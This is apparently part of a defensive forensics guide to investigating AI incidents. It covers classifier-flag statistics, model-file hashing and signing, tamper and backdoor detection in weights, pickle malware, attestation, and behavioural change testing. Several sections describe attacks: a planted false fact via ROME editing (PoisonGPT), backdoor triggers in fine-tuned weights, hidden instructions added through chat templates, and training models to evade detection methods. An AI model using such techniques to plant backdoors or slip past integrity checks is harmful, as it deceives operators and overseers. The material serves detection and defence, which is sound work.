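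An investigator can recount flagged replies at a different threshold only if the log records scores. If the log omits replies that passed, the investigator can recount only at a higher threshold than the one in use at the time. Suppose the threshold was 0.80 on 12 August and 0.60 on 13 August. The investigator could recount 13 August at 0.80, because the log would include every reply that scored above 0.60. They could not recount 12 August at 0.60, because the log would have no scores for replies between 0.60 and 0.80.

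A new classifier version is harder to correct for than a new threshold, because a score of 0.80 may not mean the same thing in both versions. The investigator has to rerun a single version on the outputs from the whole period. The investigator should also check any sudden fall in flags, because an intruder may have removed the filter. On Amazon Bedrock, deleting a guardrail creates a `DeleteGuardrail` event in CloudTrail.

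The share of flagged replies can rise even if the classifier and threshold stay the same, because customers have started asking different questions. The date of the rise is therefore a lead, which investigators can compare with records of changes to documents, settings and software. They can then test the model against a behavioural baseline to check whether the model itself changed.

### Estimating how many outputs were harmful

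Neither 8,000 flags nor 8,000 incidents is the number the company needs. Some flags are false, and the classifier missed some harmful replies. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. If p is the share of all replies that are harmful, the flagged share is

0.008 = 0.90p + 0.005(1 − p)

The first term is the harmful replies that the classifier caught, and the second is the false flags. Solving for p gives

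p = (0.008 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.003 / 0.895 ≈ 0.00335

or about 3,350 replies in a million. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The result depends heavily on the false-flag rate. The second column of figures below assumes that the rate is really 0.7 per cent.

| Estimate | False-flag rate of 0.5% | False-flag rate of 0.7% |
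|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 3,350 | 1,120 |
| Harmful replies that the classifier flagged | 3,020 | 1,010 |
| Harmful replies that it missed | 335 | 112 |
| False flags | 4,980 | 6,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 38% | 13% |

An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-flag rate cuts the estimate by two-thirds. At a rate of 0.8 per cent the estimate would be zero, because false flags would account for all 8,000. Above that the formula gives a negative number, so the assumed rates don't fit the log. The catch rate matters much less. If it were 80 per cent instead of 90, the estimate would only rise to about 3,770.

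A small test gives only a rough estimate of a classifier's false-flag rate. If a developer ran the classifier on 1,000 harmless replies and it flagged five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. The developer would need well over 10,000 harmless replies to distinguish a rate of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.7 per cent with reasonable confidence.

The investigator can make the estimate less sensitive to errors in the false-flag rate by using only the days when the chatbot was misbehaving. Suppose this lasted four days, with 200,000 replies and 4,000 flags at the original threshold. The flagged share is then 2 per cent and the formula again gives about 3,350, but a false-flag rate of 0.7 per cent lowers the estimate only to about 2,910. The other 16 days had 800,000 replies and 4,000 flags. If almost all of those replies were harmless, their flagged share, 0.5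 per cent, is a direct estimate of the false-flag rate. That rate applies to the incident only if harmless replies during it resembled those on ordinary days.

If people read a random sample of the flagged replies, they can estimate how many are harmful without knowing the false-flag rate. If they read 400 of the 8,000 and find 152 harmful, then about 3,040 flagged replies are harmful, with a margin of roughly 380 either way. Dividing by the catch rate gives about 3,380 harmful replies in total, including those the classifier missed.

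The investigator still needs separate evidence to estimate the catch rate. Reading unflagged replies at random is slow, because only about one in 3,000 would be harmful. If the log kept their scores, it is better to read replies that scored just below the threshold. The investigator then has to weight the results, because those replies aren't typical of everything that passed.

The action field shows whether the software blocked the replies it flagged. If it blocked them all, only the 335 replies it missed reached customers. If it only recorded flags, all 3,350 did. AWS calls recording without blocking detect mode, and an example in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has `detected` set to true and `action` set to `NONE`. Searching such a log only for blocked items would find nothing. Both figures count replies, and the number of customers may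 be lower because one customer may have received several.

### Published error rates

Anthropic has tested classifiers meant to stop a model from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an automated test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86 per cent of the attacks worked without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a later design, reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on real traffic.

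Refusals on real traffic reasonably approximate false flags when nearly all the traffic is harmless. But these two rates should not go into the chatbot calculation, because they come from filters that look for a different kind of harm in different conversations. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, the same 8,000 flags would give about 4,690 harmful replies at a false-flag rate of 0.38 per cent, and about 8,340 at 0.05 per cent.

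Even a vendor's figures for the right classifier may not fit the incident. The test set might consist of short English questions, while the affected conversations were long and partly in Polish. Attackers also test their wording against filters, so the classifier may catch a much smaller share of harmful text during an attack than it ordinarily does. The best check is to have people label outputs from the incident without knowing the classifier's scores. At least two people should label some of the same outputs, because they may disagree about what counts as harmful.

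### Re-scoring stored outputs

If the company kept the text, it can run a newer classifier over the old replies. This makes scores comparable across the whole period and may find replies that the first classifier missed. Amazon's ApplyGuardrail can assess stored text without calling the language model.

The investigator should first rerun the original classifier on the stored text, if that version is still available. The provider of a hosted classifier may already have replaced it. If the new scores nearly match the old ones, the stored text and settings are probably the same as what the classifier received at the time. A large difference may mean that someone shortened the text, or that the original classifier also saw the customer's question and the new test left it out.

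The newer classifier then scores every reply, including those that the old one passed. Re-scoring only the 8,000 flagged replies would remove false flags but could not find harmful replies that the old classifier missed. People should read a sample of the replies on which the two classifiers disagree, and the report should include both sets of results with the classifiers' versions and thresholds.

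A newer version of the classifier isn't necessarily more accurate on the incident. If its developers trained it on examples from the same attack, it will perform better on those examples than on unfamiliar ones. The investigator should therefore measure its errors on labelled replies that the developers never had. The timeline should still record the original action after re-scoring, because a reply that the new classifier flags in October still reached the customer in August.

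### The privacy cost of keeping the text

The main obstacle to logging everything customers type into chatbots is that they type names, medical details and passwords, which makes the logs attractive to thieves. AWS accepts in its incident-response guidance that a company may decide against logging prompts and replies for privacy or legal reasons, and suggests masking sensitive data in the logs it does keep. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since a million replies at 2 kilobytes each take up about 2 gigabytes.

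Masking can remove evidence along with private details. If a filter replaced every account number in the invoice assistant's stored text with a tag, an investigator could not tell the supplier's real account from the attacker's. One solution is to keep the original text encrypted, give staff the masked copy for routine work, and require a second person's approval to open the original.

A company that keeps no transcripts may still store personal data in its classifier log. When ApplyGuardrail finds a name or address, its response repeats the matched text. The response described in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* gives only the type of data and its position in the message. This exposes less personal data, but the position is useless without the original message.

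If the log stores a hash instead of the text, investigators can't read or re-score the text from the log alone. They could still use the hash to confirm that a reply recovered from a customer's phone is the one the classifier scored. A hash also does little to hide short, predictable text such as an account number, because someone can hash every plausible number and look for a match. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

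A reasonable compromise is to keep all text for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and keep scores, versions and keyed hashes for longer. Once an incident begins, the company suspends deletion for the affected period. Keeping only flagged text would protect more people's privacy, but investigators would be unable to find the replies the classifier missed.

### How classifier flags differ from antivirus and intrusion alerts

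Many antivirus alerts come from a signature, a pattern taken from a known malicious file. Such an alert usually names the type of malware, and the program often quarantines the file so that an analyst can examine it. Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection program, includes the number and revision of the matching rule in its alerts. By contrast, a classifier log entry such as "prompt attack, high confidence" doesn't identify a known attack, and there may be no rule that an analyst can read to see why the text scored highly.

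When attacks are rare, an intrusion detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts. The same problem arose with the chatbot, where only 38 per cent of the flags were right. Security teams deal with this partly by looking for repeated alerts and supporting evidence from other systems.

Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* applies this approach to Amazon's guardrail records. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour for repeated high-confidence blocks. Because the searches overlap, one block can count towards as many as six of them, so the number of alerts is a poor measure of the number of attempts. The rule is suited to detecting someone who keeps probing a model. It would not detect a single malicious invoice, or an attack made while the guardrail is in detect mode, where the recorded action is never "blocked".

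## Checking model files against known checksums

A sudden rise in classifier flags can mean that someone changed the model itself. If the company holds the model's files, an investigator can test this by hashing them and comparing the results with hashes recorded before the incident. This usually takes minutes.

### Which files to hash

Publishers usually split a large model's weights into several files, called shards. Some much smaller files also affect the model's behaviour, and an intruder can change several of them with a text editor. The file names below follow Hugging Face conventions.

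| File | Typical name | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards | `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors` | Change any behaviour or plant a backdoor |
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones | `adapter_model.safetensors` | Much the same, with a smaller file |
| Tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model reads | `tokenizer.json` | Make the model read one word as another |
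| Chat template, which joins the system prompt and messages into one text | `chat_template.jinja` | Add a hidden instruction to every prompt |
| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Change how random the replies are, or load different code |
| Inference code, which runs the model | Python files and installed packages | Alter the input or the reply |

In the invoice case, one extra line in the chat template could make the model accept new bank details from any invoice, and every weight file would still match its checksum.

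The procedure has four steps:

1. List the files the server uses, starting from its launch command and settings. A listing of the model's folder isn't enough, because an adapter may be somewhere else.
2. Compute the SHA-256 hash of each file, working on the forensic copy.
3. Compare the hashes with a manifest, which is a list of files and their hashes from before the incident. Check the manifest's signature first, and treat missing or extra files as mismatches.
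4. Find out which files the running server actually loaded.

Hashing is quick even for large models. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 GB, and a disk that reads 2 GB per second can read all of it in 70 seconds. A single processor core may compute SHA-256 more slowly than the disk reads, but several cores can each hash a different shard. Reading the same model from a network drive at 100 MB per second takes about 23 minutes.

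The fourth step matters because an intruder could install an altered weight file, restart the server and then put the original back. The files on disk would match the manifest while the server kept answering requests with the altered model. The investigator should therefore compare the server's start time with the times of file changes. On Linux, the list of files that a process has mapped into memory marks any that have since been deleted or replaced.

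Startup logs can also help identify the model version. NVIDIA distributes models in containers, packaged with the software needed to run them. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the container's startup log records the selected model profile, and a file inside the container links that profile to a specific model version. If the logs don't match the files on disk, a memory image may show which weights were running.

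### Who vouches for the manifest

An intruder could rewrite a manifest, just as they could a log's hash chain, so the publisher should sign the manifest with a key the intruder can't access.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard model-signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher hashes the files in the release, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing does not change the model. The recipient checks the signature with the public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. Each manifest entry also contains the file's path, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Renaming a file can therefore cause a mismatch even if its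 contents are the same.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the files. OMS accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys and Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. With a self-signed certificate, no outside party has confirmed who the signer is.

Sigstore ties a model's signature to a login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a design in which the training program obtains a short-lived certificate that names the developer or the training job, then signs the model. A transparency log stores the certificate and the signature. An investigator can search that log for signatures in the company's name that nobody authorised, which could expose an insider who signed an altered model.

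Only some publishers and model hubs use signing:

- **NVIDIA** has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- **IBM** signs its Granite models, including all the Granite 4.0 versions on Hugging Face that IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* covers. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature. Version 4.2 and earlier use a Sigstore identity and later versions use a certificate, so the investigator needs the right instructions for each release.
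- **Kaggle**, Google's hub, has a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF.

A signature can only reveal changes made after signing. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature would not reveal a change made between training and publication. Its catalogue includes Meta's Llama models, whose signatures show that NVIDIA published the files, but not that Meta made them. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying at every later step, but notes that even this assumes nobody has compromised the training machines.

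The investigator should save the certificate, the expected signer's name and the exact verification command. An impostor can produce a valid signature under another name, so a check that accepts any signer is almost useless. IBM publishes the certificate fingerprints that a successful check should display. The command can also skip some files, leaving them unchecked.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the files are the same as those in the manifest, but not that those files were clean when someone recorded the hashes, or that they produced a particular reply. The company may run several servers, and the one that handled the invoice may have had a different adapter.

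A checksum match verifies only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined deployments where the weights were signed but the templates and metadata were not, and found that an attack through the unsigned files still worked. Signing the whole release and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open hubs, where developers treat templates as code they can freely edit. A company that edits the template after downloading a model should therefore hash and sign its own version.

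On ordinary servers, file-integrity monitors such as Tripwire and AIDE recheck file hashes on a schedule. This method suits weight files well, because they should change only when the company installs a new model. Operating-system files change with every update, so someone has to separate the expected changes from the suspicious ones.

Scheduled checks can also date a change. If the hashes matched at 02:00 on 13 September but not at 02:00 on 14 September, the file changed during those 24 hours. An intruder who altered the file and restored it between two checks would leave no mismatch. Administrators may also have excluded very large files to save time, so the investigator should confirm that the weights were on the monitoring list.

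### Harmless mismatches

People often repackage models for practical reasons, and any repackaging changes the hash of the whole file. Weight files consist of named arrays of numbers, called tensors, which an investigator can hash separately.

| Operation | Whole-file hash | Tensor hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-sharding, which divides the same weights among files differently | Changes | Stay the same |
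| Rewriting the metadata | Changes | Stay the same |
| Converting to another format at the same precision | Changes | Usually stay the same, unless the converter rearranges the arrays |
| Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory | Changes | Most change |

Quantisation causes the most difficulty, because the only way to check a quantised file against the original is to repeat the process. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a common format for running quantised models on personal computers. None documented the publisher's build process fully enough for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly by following it.

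They then tried to rebuild eight quantised files from four of these repositories. The information on the publishers' pages was enough to reproduce only one. When they also had the precision of each tensor and a compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight on ordinary PC processors. The compiler setting decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This tiny difference can change the scale that the program chooses for a whole block of weights.

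A rebuilt model file can therefore look heavily altered even when nobody has tampered with it. In one such case, only 140 of 335 tensors matched the published file. Publishers may also give the quantiser a calibration file that shows which weights matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, 141 of the 335 tensors in the resulting model changed.

Statistical tests can distinguish some tampering from these harmless differences, but not all of it. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to 0.2 per cent of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and a targeted edit went undetected. A company that quantises its own models can avoid most of this problem by hashing the finished file on the day it makes it and keeping the calibration file, program version and build settings. The hash will reveal any later change, and an investigator can use the saved settings to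 check that the quantised file came from the original weights.

### Locating a real change

If nobody can explain a mismatch, the investigator compares the suspect file with the trusted copy tensor by tensor. The number and position of the changed tensors suggest how someone made the change. A full round of further training usually changes nearly every tensor. An adapter merged into the weights often changes the same few matrices in every layer. A change to a single matrix suggests a direct edit.

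In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin directly edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to make it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent.

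A toxicity test wouldn't be expected to catch a false claim about the moon, so that result is less alarming than it sounds. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. Still, they showed that a general benchmark can miss a single planted fact. Comparing the file's checksum with that of EleutherAI's own copy would have revealed the change immediately, but anyone who relied on a hash from the fake page would have found a match.

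Huynh and Hardouin used an editing method called ROME, which changes one matrix in a middle layer. It replaces the matrix W with

W′ = W + uvᵀ

where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. Every row of the difference W′ − W is then a multiple of the same row. In a tiny example, the rows of the difference might be (2, −4, 6), (1, −2, 3) and (−1, 2, −3), which are all multiples of (1, −2, 3). Rounding blurs the pattern slightly in a real file, but ordinary training is very unlikely to produce it in one matrix and leave every other tensor untouched.

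The difference in weights shows where the edit is, but not which answer it planted. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the planted answer without the original weights. They made hundreds of known edits to a model, then trained another part of it to output the planted answer when given only the edited matrix. For ROME edits to GPT-J, the method recovered the right answer 97.6 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent of the time for kinds of facts not used to train it. In the PoisonGPT case, this could let an investigator recover "Yuri Gagarin" without knowing which question to ask.

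The method requires knowing which matrix was edited and making practice edits to the same kind of model. It did poorly on edits made with AlphaEdit, which leave a fainter trace of the new answer, but worked on several other editing methods. Finding the edited matrix without a trusted copy is harder in some models than in others. In GPT-J, an edit makes the matrix's rows point in much more similar directions than usual, but Youssef and colleagues did not find this effect in Llama 3.

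They could also undo many edits by removing the strongest components of the matrix. This brought back the original answer in up to 80 per cent of cases for GPT-J and Llama 3, but only 63 per cent for Qwen2.5. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) reversed over 70 per cent of edits they had not trained on by switching off one fixed set of weights. They conclude that such edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it. If the company has the original file, it should reinstall that file and use these methods only to learn what the attacker changed.

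### Recovering a backdoor from the weights

A backdoor added by further training is harder to interpret because the training changes many tensors at once. The investigator most wants to know its trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for it by measuring how strongly the weight changes act on each token in the model's vocabulary. Any further training favours some tokens, so he compares each score with scores from a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model, and the method finds nothing useful without this comparison.

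For one model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors Khilar counted. The models were small, with well under a billion weights, and were trained on an artificial task about capital cities. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep their scores low, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors still worked.

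Finding the trigger does not identify the weights responsible for the backdoor. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that his method reads, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. A company should therefore replace the whole model.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding what a backdoor makes a model do. The researchers planted backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and translated the differences from the original into ranked lists of words. Their best method put a word describing the hidden behaviour among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which word to look for, and an investigator would have to recognise it in a list of unrelated words.

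The researchers also trained harmless control models on prompts that contained the same triggers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model, so a suspicious word is only a lead until someone tests whether it changes the model's behaviour. Reordering the model's internal units hid the backdoor from a comparison of weights, while training the model to act normally on clean text hid it from a comparison of outputs. An investigator who has both models should therefore do both comparisons.

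*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes work towards a system that can answer plain-language questions about any weight difference, but its tests mostly cover simple differences that a single answer can describe. For now, an investigator can usually prove that weights changed and show where, but can explain the effect only in favourable cases.

### Model files that contain malware

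The best-known model format that can carry malware is pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. When software loads the file, those instructions can call functions, including ones that download files or start programs. An investigator can analyse a malicious pickle file much like any other malware.

The safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only arrays and a short description of them. A repository with safetensors weights may still include Python code that the loading software runs, so the weight format alone doesn't make a download safe.

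Risky files can spread through reuse. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) flagged 16,977 models in 5,040 Hugging Face repositories as vulnerable. Developers had used 136 of them to make 419 further models, and 657 appeared in at least one web application hosted on Hugging Face. A vulnerable model isn't necessarily malicious, so these figures don't measure how many attacks took place.

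Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions before anyone loads them. Many compare the functions in a file with a list of known dangerous ones, so they miss harmful functions that aren't on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) showed this with test files that two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, did not flag. One file wrote to the disk through a standard Python library that ModelScan's list did not cover. ModelTracer, which runs the file and monitors its behaviour, missed it because it did not classify writing a file as malicious. ModelTracer did detect a different test file that ModelScan had missed, but only after the harmful function had run.

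A company can use scan results as a baseline if it records the file's hash, the scanner's version and rules, the settings and the full output. Suppose a model passed a scan in June and fails one in October. If its hash is the same, the file hasn't changed, and the June scanner probably lacked the rule that caught it. If the hash is different, the investigator should run the October scanner on the June file too. A warning on both files would mean that the suspicious content was already there in June, before the file changed.

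A clean malware scan also doesn't show whether a model has been poisoned. The harmful edit to GPT-J was in the ordinary numbers of a weight file, which contained no program for a scanner to find.

### Attestation for models on someone else's servers

A company that rents its model can't hash the files. Hardware attestation is a partial substitute. It relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. In a typical design:

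1. The customer sends the provider's machine a random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
2. The hardware produces a report with a hash of the software in the protected environment and the random number, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value.
4. The customer encrypts its prompts with a key from the report, so that only the attested environment can read them.

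The attestation report proves something about the model only if it covers the weights. The hardware often hashes only the software that starts the environment, and that software must then hash the weight files and add the result to the report. If the software later loads an adapter without recording it, the report will be out of date. Without the encryption in step 4, the provider could attest one machine and send the customer's prompts to another.

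The customer also needs a trustworthy hash to compare against. A provider that keeps its weights secret can publish their hash, but outsiders can't inspect the files behind it. After an incident, the customer can use the hash to confirm that the model hasn't changed since last month, but not that it was clean then. The check also depends on secure hardware environments, which researchers have repeatedly broken. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine.

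Attestation has to be in place before the incident. A report the customer requests on 20 September describes the machine on that day, so it can't show which model handled an invoice on the 14th. The company should therefore save each report with the session identifier from its own log.

If the provider offers no attestation, the customer can't verify the model name that the provider's software includes in each reply. The only test left is to compare the model's current answers with those from before the incident.

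## Comparing a model's behaviour with an earlier baseline

Comparing a model's current answers with older ones is useful for rented models, and also when every checksum matches but the assistant behaves differently. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) gives two examples from 2025. Rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt in X's version of the chatbot Grok three times. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

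### Recording the baseline

A behavioural baseline has to exist before the incident, unless the company still has a trusted copy of the old model to run. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the inputs. For the invoice assistant, these could be several hundred test invoices, some of them with hidden instructions, saved as files with their hashes.
2. Record the exact model name, the system prompt, the tool list, the software versions and the sampling settings. The most important sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token.
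3. Run each input several times, in a new session each time, and spread the runs over the day.
4. Save every raw reply with its time and request identifier. If the provider returns log probabilities, save those too. They are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest next tokens.
5. Repeat the runs on a schedule, with the same inputs and settings.
6. Test whether the difference between two periods is larger than chance would produce.

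Raw replies are more useful than scores because nobody knows in June what an investigator will want to count in October. After the invoice incident, the company would want to know how often the assistant used to change bank details without asking anyone. It can count those cases in the old replies even if nobody measured them at the time.

The test inputs should look like ordinary work and stay private. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and send only those to the model it advertises.

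It also helps to keep one baseline for the whole assistant and another for the bare model with a short, fixed prompt. If only the whole assistant's answers have changed, the company should look at its own prompts, documents and software before it blames the provider.

### Why the same input gives different answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why.

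Computers round numbers after each calculation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server processes requests from many users together in a batch. When the batch size changes, the server may split up the additions differently, which slightly changes the model's numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token. Users can't see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

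Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

No answer made up more than 7.8 per cent of the responses, so two runs of this prompt would match exactly less than 8 per cent of the time. An investigator who ran it once before an incident and once after would very probably find a difference, even if nobody had changed the model.

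When Thinking Machines replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the new routines. A company that runs its own model could record its baseline this way, and a single changed token would then be evidence that something had changed, though the cause could be harmless, such as a new graphics card or software version.

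Customers of a hosted model normally can't choose the server's arithmetic routines, so they have to report their findings as rates with error bars, such as "the assistant changed the bank details in 30 of 590 test runs, or 5.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.6 to 7.2".

### A two-sample test, step by step

Counting one kind of bad reply only detects changes in that behaviour. To find out whether the replies have changed in any way, an investigator can use a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted one to language models. Their statistic, the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, is

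D = (average similarity within the baseline) + (average similarity within the later replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If nothing has changed, replies from different periods are about as similar as replies from the same period, and D is close to zero. The test compares only replies to the same prompt. The similarity measure that worked best was the number of positions at which two replies have the same token or character.

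Here is a tiny example with one prompt and replies of four words:

| Run | Baseline reply | Later reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | check with supplier first | change the account now |
| 2 | check with supplier first | change the account now |
| 3 | check with manager first | check the account first |

The three pairs of baseline replies match in 4, 3 and 3 positions, which averages 3.33. The pairs of later replies match in 4, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.67. The nine mixed pairs average only 0.67. So

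D ≈ 3.33 + 2.67 − 2 × 0.67 ≈ 4.67

To find out whether 4.67 is unusually large, the investigator pools all six replies, divides them into two groups of three in each of the 20 possible ways, and recalculates D each time. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a D as high as 4.67, so the p-value, the share of divisions with a D at least that high, is 2/20, or 0.10. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so it isn't enough to conclude that the assistant has changed.

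Three replies per period could not have met that standard, because swapping the two groups always produces a difference of the same size as the real one. With four replies per period there are 70 possible divisions, so the lowest possible p-value falls to about 0.03. Real tests use hundreds of replies, and the software tries a random sample of divisions instead of all of them.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. They used 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, and compared original models with versions that had been quantised or altered to leave a hidden mark in their text. The median power was 77.4 per cent, so in the median case the test missed the change nearly a quarter of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training examples were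 computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test may therefore help an investigator who doesn't know what an intruder trained the model to do.

In summer 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models from nine companies, counting each provider's version of each model as one endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

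*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. On maths and science questions, the answers from one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed significantly from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test would not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

### How many responses to collect

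Suppose the baseline shows that the assistant changes bank details without asking in 2 per cent of runs, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 5 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants 80 per cent power. The number of responses needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the company should plan for about 590.

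If it then found 12 bad responses in the first 590 and 30 in the second 590, the p-value would be about 0.005. The estimated rise would be 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is still quite uncertain.

The number of responses needed depends most on the size of the change. The company would need about 3,800 responses per period to detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, but fewer than 50 per period to detect a rise from 2 to 20 per cent.

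The baseline needs to be large enough from the start, because nobody can add to it once the provider has retired the old model. With 100 baseline responses, an investigator could not reliably detect a rise in a behaviour's rate from 2 to 5 per cent, however many later responses they collected.

The formula also assumes that the responses are independent. If 590 responses come from ten invoices, one unusual invoice could account for most of the bad responses, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. It's better to use several hundred invoices and run each a few times. The analysis should then treat each invoice as a unit, for example by resampling whole invoices when calculating the interval.

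### Newer ways to detect a swapped or altered model

Model Equality Testing is too expensive to run every hour on many endpoints, so later researchers looked for cheaper signals.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, together with its log probabilities. The log probabilities vary between requests, but their averages are stable. The method compares the averages from two periods and shuffles the samples to get a p-value, much as in the example above. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training. Adapters were harder to detect because they change the model much less.

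Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, they developed B3IT in 2026, a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for short prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the reply. At temperature zero, the model sometimes produces one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same word comes out every time. If the two words were equally common before, an unchanged model would give ten identical replies in a row only once in 512 attempts. The researchers found usable prompts for 78 per cent of 131 endpoints.

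*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a different problem, where a provider sends only some of the requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so the method suits models with published weights. For each reply, the auditor calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where s measures how surprising each token is to the advertised model, H is the surprise one would expect on average, and σ² is its variance. Replies from the advertised model usually score near zero. The method counts those that score above 3 and compares the number with what honest providers might produce. Before counting, it adjusts for temperature, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together.

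| Method | Source | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Replies from both periods or both models | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Log probabilities from both periods | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| B3IT | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | First words from both periods | AUC of 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly tests |
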